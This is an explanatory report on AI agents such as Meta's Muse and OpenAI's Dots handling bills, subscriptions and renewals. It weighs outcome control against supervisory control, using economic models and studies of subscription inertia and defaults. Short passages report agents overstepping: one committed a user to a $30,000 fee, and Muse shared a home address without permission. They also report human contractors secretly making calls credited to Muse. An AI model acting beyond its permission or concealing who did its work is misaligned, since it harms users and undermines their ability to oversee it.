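# Does delegating household administration to AI agents increase or erode people's control?

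## What would it mean to keep real control of household administration?

Household administration is the recurring paperwork of a home: bills, subscriptions, insurance, renewals, refunds, bookings and complaints. Most people do it themselves, often late, and never get to some of it. In 2026 several technology companies began offering AI agents that take over parts of it. An agent here means an AI system that acts for a user, for example by cancelling a contract or paying a bill, rather than only giving advice. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, makes a similar distinction. An assistant may look things up and answer, while an agent uses what it finds to plan and carry out several steps, including payments. The regulators list "life admin", such as renewing policies, among the uses consumers could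 benefit from.

"Control" of household administration can mean that things turn out the way a household wants, or that the household knows what is going on and can step in. An agent can improve the first while eroding the second, so the two need separate names, but a few other terms need defining first.

### One month of paperwork

An ordinary March for a couple with one child might go like this. On the 2nd, their electricity bill is paid automatically. On the 5th, their broadband price rises by $20 because an introductory rate has ended. On the 9th, a language app starts charging $13 a month because one of them began a free trial in February and forgot about it. On the 12th, their car insurer writes that the policy will renew on the 30th at a higher premium. They have to return two pairs of children's shoes to the shop by the 17th. An airline owes them $140 for a cancelled flight, but will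 pay only if somebody fills in a form. They also have a parking ticket that doubles at the end of the month.

Each of these has a default, which is what happens if the couple do nothing, and nearly all the defaults leave them worse off. The broadband stays at the new price, the app keeps charging, the policy renews, the shoes sit unreturned in the hall and the airline keeps the $140. The couple have every right they need to cancel, switch, return and claim, and they probably would if someone went through the list with them.

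But on the 9th neither of them was thinking about a language app. This is inattention, which means not considering a decision at all in a given period. If they had thought of it, they would have faced a switching cost, which is the time, effort or money needed to leave an arrangement. Inertia is when people stay with an arrangement they no longer prefer, because of either inattention or switching costs.

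Some switching costs are unintended, since comparing car insurance is tedious even on an honest website. Sellers create others, for example with dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or obstruct users against their own interests. A company might let customers join in two taps but require a phone call to cancel. That call often opens a retention flow, the series of offers, surveys and extra steps that a company puts in front of a customer who tries to leave. Firms earn enough from these obstacles that investors discuss them openly. *The death of the internet 'built for human eyeballs' is still 'underappreciated'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes two Bank of America analysts who call inconvenience "the main moat against AI", where a moat is whatever protects a business from competition.

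### The agents of 2026

The product with the widest reach is Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half (NPR, *AI agents can save you money*, 2026). That figure gives little indication of how many of the agents handle bills. Meta says the most common use is shopping.

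Muse can take on longer jobs as well as single errands. A user can set a goal, such as negotiating a bill, and the agent draws up a plan, keeps working after the user closes the app, and comes back when it needs approval, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout*. It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and the user can see a log of what the agent has done and plans to do. Most people pay nothing, but TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month.

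For household administration, Muse's phone calls may matter more than its shopping. Meta announced a wider trial of calls in mid-September, and by 12 November Muse could make appointments and reservations and wait on hold, though only for paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston interviewed by NPR, had it cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate another down, saving him about $500 a year in total. Other users have posted about forgotten subscriptions that Muse found and cancelled, a lower internet bill, product returns and parking tickets; ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) includes several of these accounts. Because people post their successes, these accounts don't show how often Muse succeeds.

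OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. A user gives a dot a goal and limits what it may do alone, and it works in the background. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) notes that OpenAI is aiming first at high-end subscribers, mostly developers, so Dots are for now less of a household product than Muse. Start-ups have entered the market too. *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (CBS News) describes Megan Roszak, a San Francisco executive coach with eleven-year-old twins, who uses an agent from a company named Wajo to handle returns she used to neglect. She said that she got $250 back and that having the agent book her electric company saved her about 40 minutes.

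### Noticing, recommending, deciding, executing

"The agent handles it" can describe quite different arrangements, depending on which of four jobs the agent has taken over: noticing that a decision is needed, recommending what to do, making the decision, and carrying it out.

Lindsey's first experience with Muse shows noticing, recommending, deciding and executing as separate steps. He had asked it to clear out old emails. Without being asked, it also noticed a receipt for dress shirts he had bought for about $70 and an advertisement from the same store, now selling the same shirts for less. It recommended asking for a price match. Lindsey decided to try and carried it out himself, writing to customer service, which refused. Muse then suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, he pasted it in, and the store refunded $54.11. He could have done all of it without an agent, but he "never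 would have thought of it", so what he had lacked was the noticing. Muse later took over execution as well, when it telephoned to cancel his subscription.

Of the jobs in household administration, deciding is the one people are most likely to hand over without noticing. CBS News reported on a man named Heyneman whose agent, running on a service from the company Tasklet, won him a place at a gathering of powerful people for a $30,000 fee he could not afford. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, explained that such things can happen when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. That is no doubt true, but people's wishes about their own affairs conflict all the time (get the cheapest policy, don't change the garage we use). Whoever settles such a conflict makes the decision, and in Heyneman's case that was the software.

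Product descriptions tend to blur the distinction between giving advice and taking action. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot, OpenAI's AI agent, can "suggest or complete next steps". OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, promises finished work before the user has thought to ask for it. Shoppers seem to care about the distinction. NPR cites surveys in which people grow more comfortable with agents but still want to make the final purchase themselves.

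Two mechanisms maintain the division between what the user decides and what the agent decides. One is the approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Both Muse and Dots show one before sensitive actions. The other is standing delegation, authority that a person gives once and that stays in force until someone changes or withdraws it. The couple's instruction to "cancel anything we haven't used for sixty days" is a standing delegation. They chose the rule, but the agent then decides, case by case, what counts as use.

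Muse lets users limit permissions to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and it lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. Meta's executives said Muse doesn't prompt at every step because people who are prompted for every small action start approving by reflex. That concern is reasonable, though the evidence on how much users really check comes later in this report. The concern also means that a product like Muse must rely on standing delegation to be useful.

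### Who decides when only one side knows

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Its examples, drawn from companies and governments, include shareholders with little control over their board and top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. In a household, formal control is the right to decide, overrule or revoke. Real control is effective influence over what happens, and it requires knowing enough to use that right.

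Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), and several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one of them is bad enough that picking blind would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and pays a cost *g*(*E*) in time and effort that climbs faster the more certain she wants to be. The agent learns it with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she doesn't know and the agent does, he proposes *his* favourite, which on average is worth α*B* to her. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests coincide. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

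*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

and the agent's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She has kept the right to overrule him throughout. She doesn't use it, because an uninformed principal who overrules an informed agent will probably do worse. Rubber-stamping in this model is no lapse of character. It is the sensible thing to do for someone who hasn't looked.

The couple's car insurance can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Here, "nothing happens" means the old policy renews, and the best available policy would save them $100 compared with that. To have a chance *E* of finding the best policy, they must spend evening time they value at 125*E*² dollars. On their own, they do best by putting in enough effort for a 40% chance.

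If the couple now have an agent, it might find out what the policies are worth 90% of the time and share their favourite 80% of the time. In the model, the couple keep checking until the benefit of a little more checking equals the extra effort, or (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*). A good agent reduces that benefit, so their optimal effort falls to a level that gives them about an 11% chance of knowing for themselves. The agent's choice then prevails 80% of the time, and the couple end up with the right policy 75% of the time, up from 40%.

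Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fully fit a household with an AI agent, for two reasons. First, their subordinate is a person, who puts in less work when the boss keeps overruling him, and much of their case for leaving subordinates alone rests on that. Software doesn't work less when it is overruled, so a household has one less reason than a manager to hold back. The second difference makes delegation riskier for the household. The model assumes that the agent's preferred option, even when it isn't the principal's, still does her some good, or at least no harm. A $30,000 ticket breaks that assumption. A footnote in their paper covers this kind of case. When one of the options would hurt the principal, she can still use her authority without knowing which one it is, by withholding approval until the agent has shown that the harmful option is ruled out. A household could do the same, for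 instance by refusing any renewal that arrives without the total price and the notice period.

The paper also lists conditions that shift real authority towards the agent while formal authority stays where it was, and a home meets several of them. A principal in charge of too many things has little time to learn about each, and endorses poor projects as a result. The couple had seven items to deal with in March, which was a quiet month. Urgency has the same effect, because a short deadline leaves time for only a cursory look. The British regulators have a related worry that users will find it harder to follow agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. A seller can also create urgency by offering a discount that lasts only as long as the phone call.

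Standing delegation resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse its decisions afterwards with some effort. She will do so only when the loss outweighs that effort. If undoing a mistaken cancellation takes half an hour on the phone, she will leave any mistake that matters less to her than that half hour. The couple kept paying for the language app for the same reason.

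They also distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's choice to leave unimportant matters alone and step in only on important ones, which keeps the idea of control from becoming absurdly strict. A couple who tell the agent to do as it likes with anything under $15 a month have decided what needs their attention, whereas a couple who approve a $900 policy without opening it are rubber-stamping. An activity log would look the same in both cases, a row of agent decisions that nobody overruled, so a low rate of refusals is weak evidence either way.

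### Outcome control and supervisory control

In the insurance example, the chance that the couple got the policy they would have wanted rose from 40% to 75%, while the chance that they themselves knew which policy that was fell from 40% to 11%. The first figure measures outcome control, which means that the household's affairs match what its members want, whoever does the work. The second measures part of supervisory control, which is a household's ability to notice what an agent does in its name, judge it, and change it in time.

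Suppose that in March the couple tell their agent to keep their insurance and broadband at the best price. It switches the car policy that month, the broadband in June and the home policy in September. The switches save them several hundred dollars, and they would have agreed to each one if asked. But when somebody backs the car into a bollard in November, neither of them can name the car insurer, and neither knows that the deductible, the part of a repair they pay themselves, rose from $500 to $1,000 in the spring.

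A good objection is that they probably didn't know the old deductible either, and most of the case for agents is based on this objection.

### Two theses

The first thesis is that agents restore choices people had lost through inattention. Nobody in that house was supervising the language app, so the seller's default applied and the couple never used their right to cancel. An agent looks like a loss of control when compared with an attentive household, but hardly any households are attentive. The realistic alternative is automatic payment on terms the seller wrote. An agent that reads every statement and will wait on hold lets people make decisions they had been neglecting. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that cancelling unused subscriptions is already a standard function, and Roszak's returns and Lindsey's shirts both involved money that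 had been all but lost through inertia.

On this view, supervisory control can rise too. Most families' records are spread across a dozen companies' emails, so a single log of everything an agent has done and plans to do would be a better record than most have ever had. The thesis is stronger still if α is high and stays high, because someone with a loyal and competent agent loses little by not checking its work. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* introduces a joint project by a consumer organisation and a Stanford laboratory that aims to achieve this with agents that are "loyal by design" and put the user's interests first.

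The second thesis is that agents shift people's inattention to the delegation itself. People use agents to save attention, and the model implies that the better an agent gets, the less its owner will check it. Without an agent, the couple neglected a dozen small arrangements separately, so each mistake stayed small. Now they neglect the one arrangement that governs all twelve, the permission they gave in March that still holds in November. That permission continues by default, and a paid agent adds another subscription. An agent that has learned a family's habits is also a nuisance to replace, and British regulators call the risk of such lock-in potentially significant.

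Early reports offer some support for this thesis. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. This was a clear case of overreach, an action beyond what the user's task called for. Meta employees raised concerns that Muse could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, relays that human contractors quietly placed some of the calls that users had handed to Muse. A user could have been happy with the result of such a call and still been wrong about who made it.

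The two theses can both hold for the same family in the first few months. They differ on what happens when the agent gets worse and nobody announces it. Suppose a bad update or a new commission deal means that the policy the couple's insurance agent favours is the right one for them 30% of the time instead of 80%. They have no reason to suspect this, so they go on checking as little as before. They now get the right policy about 35% of the time, which is worse than the 40% they managed alone. Yet in the model they are still better off after subtracting their effort, by roughly $34 to $20, because they have almost stopped spending evenings on insurance. They would have to check to discover the change, and by their own reckoning things are going fine.

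## How much do households lose through inattention and automatic renewal?

The thesis that agents restore lost choices depends on households losing a fair amount now, and published totals differ on how much they lose. *Here's How Much Subscriptions Cost The Average American* (Roepel, 2026) puts average US spending at $111 a month on subscriptions people use and $21 a month, or $252 a year, on subscriptions and fees they have forgotten. ABC7 San Francisco's *Americans wasting more than $250 a year on unused subscriptions* (2026) gives the same yearly figure and credits the technology site CNET, so the two reports probably share a source.

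Britain has about 155 million active subscriptions costing £26 billion a year, according to the UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026). Kate Dearden, a British minister, told Parliament that spending on unwanted subscriptions was £1.6 billion (Hansard, 2026). Forgotten or unwanted subscriptions therefore account for about 6% of subscription spending in the British figures, compared with about 16% in the American ones.

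People can't reliably report spending they have forgotten, which is a problem for any estimate of total losses based on surveys. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly subscription spending, and the average respondent was spending more than three times their first guess. The paper's own study instead uses payment records to see what people do when a subscription stops renewing automatically.

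### What happens when the card is replaced

When a payment card expires or its owner loses it, the new card has new details, and the subscriber usually has to enter them or the subscription stops. For that one month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

Einav and colleagues used records from a large American card network covering August 2017 to December 2021. They picked ten services in fields including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, each with at least half a million monthly subscribers in the data. The services are labelled A to J because the agreement with the network forbids naming them. The researchers kept accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, and followed the resulting 635,021 account-service pairs for about two years each.

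The share of original subscribers still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month around the time their payment card was replaced, against 2 points in other months. The difference would be small if nearly everyone who was paying wanted to be. At service I, the drops were 15 points and 1 point. The exact month of replacement isn't in the records, so the measured drop is spread over two months and the true difference is larger.

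The result doesn't seem to come from people moving their spending, including the subscription, to another card while they waited for the new one. Their spending on groceries and petrol, which involve no subscriptions, returned to its old level on the new card.

Turning lost subscribers into lost money requires an estimate of when these people would have left if nothing had held them back. Einav and colleagues built two models for this. Both start from the monthly value of the service to a subscriber minus its price, *v*, which drifts over time:

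*v*ₜ = *ρv*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *ρ* governs how far last month's value carries over and *ε* is a random shock. In the inattention model, people sign up when *v* is positive and would like to cancel as soon as it turns negative, but they consider the matter only with probability *λ* each month. The exception is the month of a new card, when everybody does. In the switching-cost model everybody is always attentive, but acting takes effort worth *κ*. In an ordinary month that effort stands in the way of cancelling, so people stay until the service is costing them more than *κ*. In a replacement month the effort stands in the way of renewing, so only people who value the service by more than *κ* above its price stay on. (Some of *κ* may be obstruction that sellers build on purpose, which the next section takes up.)

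Both models fit the data well, so the fit doesn't show which is right. Einav and colleagues lean towards inattention, partly because studies of Danish mortgages and American drug insurance compared the two mechanisms directly and found that inattention had the larger effect. In the inattention model, *λ* averages 0.18, so a typical subscriber makes an active decision about once every five and a half months. Across services, *λ* ranges from 0.045 (service I) to 0.502 (service G).

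Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of subscriptions with and without these frictions. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% at service G to 230% at service B. At B, the average subscriber stays 14.2 months, while a fully attentive one would stay 3.9 months. Switching costs raised revenue by 120% on average, with a range of 17% to 259%. In their *American Economic Review* abstract, they write that the frictions "roughly double seller revenues on average" and add that this estimate holds the initial subscribers fixed.

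The same simulations also cover subscriptions that end unless the subscriber chooses to renew them at set intervals. The table shows how much more revenue, on average, these subscriptions would still bring in than they would without inertia.

| Active renewal required | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
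| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

A choice every six months removes a little under half of the extra revenue, and a yearly one removes less than a quarter. An annual prompt comes too late for most of the waste, since the typical subscriber would have noticed within half a year anyway. (Whether forced renewal would also suit the standing permissions people give to agents is a question for later.)

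These figures measure what sellers gain, which is not the same as what subscribers lose. The simulation assumes that anyone who cancels never returns, but in the records about a fifth of those who left for two months or more came back within the 25 months observed. So some of the extra revenue comes from people whose interest dipped for a few months and then recovered, and who would have been mildly annoyed to lose the service.

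### The price of not noticing

A simple calculation gives the loss for a single subscriber. Suppose she no longer wants a service, and each month, before the payment goes out, she notices it with probability *a* and cancels at once. She makes the first unwanted payment with probability 1 − *a*, the second with probability (1 − *a*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of unwanted payments:

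(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)³ + … = (1 − *a*)/*a*

Someone with a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing an unwanted $15-a-month subscription can expect to make nine unwanted payments, or $135, while someone with an even chance can expect to make one. Einav and colleagues estimated an average chance of 0.18, which implies a loss of about $68. The loss is $318 at service I's 0.045. Each figure rises by one payment if the subscriber notices only when the charge appears on their statement.

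The losses are concentrated among the least attentive people. Raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 saves $75, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 saves only $5. A person who already checks their bank statement most months would therefore gain very little from an agent that reads it every month, at least on this kind of charge, while someone who hasn't opened a statement in months might gain a lot.

For the same reason, average attentiveness is a poor guide to average loss. If all of a service's unwilling subscribers noticed with probability 0.5, they would lose an average of $15 each. If half noticed with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average probability would still be 0.5, but the attentive half would lose less than $2 each and the other half $135, for an average of $68.

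The formula treats each month as an independent draw with the same odds, which overstates *a* for some people and understates it for others. If nobody checks the card being charged, *a* may stay close to zero for years. On the last day of a free trial, the only day that matters, *a* is close to 1 for a person who has set a reminder.

### Readers who saw it coming

The card data include only people who had already signed up. People who know that they forget to cancel may never sign up, so they would be missing from the data. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) ran a field experiment on 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper to study people before they decided whether to sign up.

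Between May and August 2018, readers who reached the newspaper's paywall received a randomly assigned trial offer. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended automatically unless the reader clicked to renew. Trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99. After the trial, a subscription cost everyone €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. The researchers excluded one of the eight groups from the main analysis because a technical error let its readers skip the payment details. They tracked subscriptions of every kind the newspaper sold until April 2020, so their count included readers who turned down the trial but bought a different subscription.

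Making the offer renew automatically reduced the share of readers who took out a subscription during the trial period by 35%, from about 35 in 10,000 to 23. Miller and colleagues estimate that raising the trial's price by about €4 would have had the same effect.

Among those who subscribed, inertia had much the same effect as in the card data. In the months after the trial, readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than readers whose trial ended by itself. The gap shrank as people cancelled, and after about a year it reversed. Over the whole period, the share of readers who ever subscribed was 23% lower among those offered automatic renewal.

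The newspaper's total revenue stayed about 2.5 cents higher per reader who saw the auto-renewing offer, though from month 16 the difference was too small to tell from chance. The offer gained it some subscribers who were slow to cancel, but lost it a larger number of willing ones.

Miller and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns to estimate how many readers are inert and how many know it. In their main estimate, about 46% of readers are inert, with an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription. That is close to the card data, where the average chance of not noticing was 82%. Only about 8% of the inert readers wrongly expect to cancel on time, while the rest know they are inert.

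Their caution makes sense because an inert reader who takes the free trial, intending to cancel when it ends, will make between five and six unwanted payments on average. These total about €175, with the first two months at the lower price, which is a lot for a few free weeks of news. A reader who foresees this and declines the trial is exercising control over her own affairs at the only point when she can count on having it.

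"Foresight" depends on how the model classifies people, though. Readers had to cancel by phone, contact page, letter or email, and one who dreaded the phone call would look much like one who knew she would forget. Both would expect cancelling to be harder than subscribing. Miller and colleagues also found signs of what they call spite, a lasting reluctance to deal with the newspaper after an auto-renewal offer, but they estimate it at only about three cents a month.

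A newspaper subscription is also easy to refuse. Readers could still read free articles or buy a one-day pass for €2. People can't turn down car insurance as easily to avoid automatic renewal, and those who avoid one risky contract can still be stuck with several others.

Einav and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual estimates based on existing customers, such as the doubling of revenue, would be smaller if people adjusted their sign-ups. But the experiment also involved a loss that doesn't appear on bank statements, because some people who would have enjoyed the newspaper went without it when they didn't trust themselves to cancel.

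### Defaults beyond subscriptions

Economists learned much of what they know about defaults from American workplace pensions. In April 1998 a large health and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a savings plan funded from pay, unless they opted out. Earlier recruits had to sign up. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared the two groups at the same length of service, 3 to 15 months, and found that 86% of the automatically enrolled employees participated, compared with 37% of those who had to sign up.

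The default also determined how much most participants saved. The company enrolled new employees at 3% of pay, and 76% of those who participated kept exactly that rate. Only about a tenth of participants hired earlier had chosen 3%. Their most common choice was 6%, the limit for the employer's matching contributions.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effects varied enormously, with 46 clearly positive, ten indistinguishable from zero and two negative. Defaults had a larger effect in consumer decisions than elsewhere, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A renewal letter has something of both, because it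 presents the policy as the one the customer already has and its tone implies that keeping it is sensible.

Forgetting only partly explains why people accept defaults. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as offering to match half of what they saved. Further experiments suggested that employees kept the default because they preferred to put off effort and because thinking through the options took mental work.

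Later work has found much smaller long-run effects. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic savings policies. Some firms enrolled new staff by default, some raised contributions each year unless the employee objected, and some did both. Projecting from the first year of employment, as is usual, and assuming that 85% of people accept the yearly increases gives an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.6%.

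Several things account for the difference. Employees left to themselves gradually signed up, raised their contributions and closed much of the gap. Many people changed jobs early, some forfeiting employer money, and they took 42% of the balances in cash when they left. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and the share fell to 29% by the third. In the end, automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income and automatic increases alone 0.2%.

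In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) finds the same fading in more than 100 American plans and a British panel, with gains that are large after 12 months but modest after 36. His model fits this pattern with a switching cost of about $250. If cancelling an app felt equally burdensome, it would be worth doing only if a person expected a $15 monthly charge to continue for another 17 months.

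People also leave defaults that fit them badly. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a pension plan whose default contribution was 12% of income, far above the usual level. A year after joining, only a quarter of people had not opted out. But a $15 charge on a card statement is easier to overlook than 12% of a salary, so the fading of defaults in pensions is weak evidence that people will cancel small unwanted charges. The estimates of *λ* suggest that many of these charges run for months.

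### When a default helps and when it exploits

The same default can help some employees and harm others. At Madrian and Shea's company, the 3% rate started many employees saving who would otherwise have saved nothing. But the researchers estimate that it also kept about 12% of new employees from choosing another rate. After an employee's first year, the company adds 50 cents to each dollar she saves, up to 6% of pay. If she earns $40,000 and would have chosen 6%, staying at 3% then costs her $600 a year in matching contributions, even though nobody set out to exploit her.

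Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov find in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans* that the best default depends on why people stay with it and on which of their choices are taken to show what they really want. The possible reasons for staying include the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring on the default figure.

For household paperwork, it is more useful to ask who profits when a customer does nothing. An employer that automatically enrols its staff in a savings plan takes on the cost of matching their contributions, whereas the newspaper earned money from subscribers who had stopped reading. Sending every customer a reminder would cost service G in the card data little, but it would cost service B most of its revenue, so a business in B's position has a strong reason not to send one.

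The consequences of an unwanted renewal and of an accidental lapse matter as well. If a streaming service lapses by accident, the subscriber misses an evening's viewing and has to re-enter a card number. If car insurance lapses by accident, the couple from the first section could be driving uninsured. Automatic renewal protects them from that. The same renewal letter also sets a separate default, which is that they accept whatever premium the insurer now charges, and this mainly protects the insurer. A rule could keep the cover going but require their consent to a higher price.

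### Staying is not always a loss of control

Most payments that people don't reconsider involve no loss of control. *UK government targets subscription traps*, a summary of British government research by the law firm BCLP, puts the share of active subscriptions that are unwanted at 5.8%, so the other 94% or so are presumably wanted. In the card data, most people kept subscribing when their card changed. Even Service I, which had the largest drop, lost only a little over 30% of its subscribers. Some of those who stayed may not have chosen to, since certain merchants can update card details automatically, but this seems unlikely to explain most of them.

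In the inattention model, roughly two-fifths of simulated revenue at the average service would disappear if subscribers were fully attentive, far more than 5.8%. Part of the gap comes from the model's assumption that people who leave never return, and part from the choice of ten large services. Forgotten, unwanted contracts could also explain some of it if the British estimate depends on what people report. An ordinary household's loss probably lies between the two figures, and nearer the lower one for contracts it uses.

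Lack of use is a helpful but imperfect sign that a subscription is being wasted. Miller and colleagues looked at website visits by readers who had paid €0.99 for a two-week trial. Of the 85 still subscribed through automatic renewal in the two weeks afterwards, about half didn't visit the site once. Around 9% of the 75 who had *actively chosen* to renew didn't visit either. The numbers are small and two weeks is a short time, but they are a reason not to cancel every idle subscription, since people also pay for a gym they mean to go back to or for cloud storage they hope never to need.

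Some waste also results from a sensible decision about time. Suppose that a household picks up one new unwanted charge of $15 a month each year, and that checking all its accounts takes an hour, which it values at $20. Checking every month takes $240 worth of time a year. Checking twice a year takes $40 worth of time and lets through about three unwanted payments, or $45, which is close to the best this household can do. The $45 will appear in statistics as waste, although the household chose how much attention to give its accounts. An agent could make the household better off by making the checks quicker, but it wouldn't be giving back any control that the household had lost.

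In Miller and colleagues' model, readers who know their own habits accept automatic renewal only if the trial is worth the risk of paying for too long. If such a reader is still paying in month four, she would rather not be, and the payment counts as inertia, but she knew the risk when she accepted the offer. A reader who was sure she would cancel in time has lost something more, because she never knowingly took that risk.

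People also benefit from not having to decide. Dearden referred in a statement to "genuine convenience for many", and for the same reason Einav and colleagues doubt that forcing people to choose every month would be wise. Choi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment suggesting that a good default frees people's attention for other tasks. In household administration, someone who doesn't have to spend an evening on the electricity contract can use it to work on an airline claim.

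These cases involve a loss of control only if the person would object on finding out. By that test, the language app in the first section is a clear loss of control. Neither economists nor software can determine whether someone would object from bank records alone.

### Who loses most

Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of card users who had ever taken a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that researchers use as a sign of low financial sophistication. These subscribers were less attentive, with an average *λ* of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for everyone else. In the inattention model, inertia raised revenue from them by 227%, compared with 87% for the others. People who borrow cash on a credit card are also likely to be short of money, so losing the same $15 probably hurts them more.

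The pension studies suggest that the effect of automatic enrolment varies with income, age and race. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, participation among the lowest-paid group was 13% when employees had to sign up and 80% when the company enrolled them. For the highest-paid group, it rose from 68% to 95%. Participation rose from 22% to 81% among Black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees, and it rose more among young employees than older ones. Choukhmane finds that automatic enrolment significantly reduces inequality in savings even after three years, when the average gain has become modest.

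The card data give little support to the idea that poorer and younger households are the easiest to exploit with a bad default, though the idea may still be right. Einav and colleagues found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where people did most of their shopping, but a postcode is only a rough guide to a person's income and age. Pension enrolment also involves forms and financial jargon that a streaming service doesn't, so patterns found in pensions may not carry over to subscriptions.

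Whether people recognise their own inertia may matter more than their income. In Miller and colleagues' main estimate, readers who are inert and don't realise it make up only about 4% of the newspaper's audience. They were up to five times as common among those who took the auto-renewing offer, because most readers who knew they were inert avoided it.

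## What do obstruction and manipulation add, and how far does the law stop them?

Sellers can create inattention and switching costs on purpose. They can design a sign-up page so that people don't notice what they are agreeing to, and a cancellation page so that those who do notice give up. The card data show only when people stopped paying, so they can't separate the effects of such designs from ordinary forgetting. Experiments and court cases come closer to separating them.

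### One customer, from sign-up to exit

Suppose Nora, from the couple in the first section, began the language app's free trial in February. The sign-up page had a large button reading "Start learning free" and asked for her card number. The price after the trial, $13 a month, appeared in grey type underneath. Further down, a pre-ticked box committed her to a paid plan from 9 March.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warns shoppers about such boxes in *Getting In and Out of Free Trials, Auto-Renewals, and Negative Option Subscriptions* (2021). A "negative option" is any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge (Rijo, *Explaining negative option billing*, 2026).

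The pre-ticked box, the hidden price and the trial that turns into a paid plan all exploit inattention. Nora never has to agree to $13 a month, and she is thinking about something else on the day she would need to cancel. A free trial that shows the price beside the button and sends a reminder two days before it ends is a good way to try an app, not a dark pattern. Still, over 13 million people, or 26% of British adults, accidentally took out a subscription in a single year, according to the head of the charity Citizens Advice in the UK government's *PM starts roll out of 'everyday fixes' on the cost of living* (2026).

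In April Nora spots the charge and tries to cancel. The app has no cancel button, but she eventually finds one on the website under "Plan benefits". It leads to a page about the twelve-day streak she will lose, where the button to continue reads "No thanks, I'll give up on Spanish". Wording that makes refusal embarrassing is called confirmshaming. She then gets a survey and an offer of three months at half price. The last page gives a telephone number that is staffed on weekdays from nine to five.

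The buried button, the survey and the phone line make it harder for her to switch because they take time. Confirmshaming also makes it harder, by causing a moment's discomfort, though some people won't feel it.

The half-price offer is harder to classify. If the app is worth $8 a month to Nora, she gains $4.50 by paying $6.50 a month for three months. But the price then returns to $13, and by that time the offer has led her to stop thinking about the subscription. If she has an 18% chance each month of considering it again, the average estimated from the card data, she can expect to make four or five more payments, each $5 above what the app is worth to her, and lose about $23.

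Obstruction and inattention also compound each other. The previous section put the expected number of unwanted payments at (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the monthly chance of noticing, and assumed that everyone who noticed managed to cancel. If an attempt succeeds only with probability *s*, and a person who gives up has to remember all over again, the number becomes

(1 − *as*)/*as*

Nora can expect about 4.6 unwanted payments, or $59, if *a* is 0.18 and the exit always works. If the exit fails for half of the people who try it, she can expect about 10, or $131.

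### Mild and aggressive patterns

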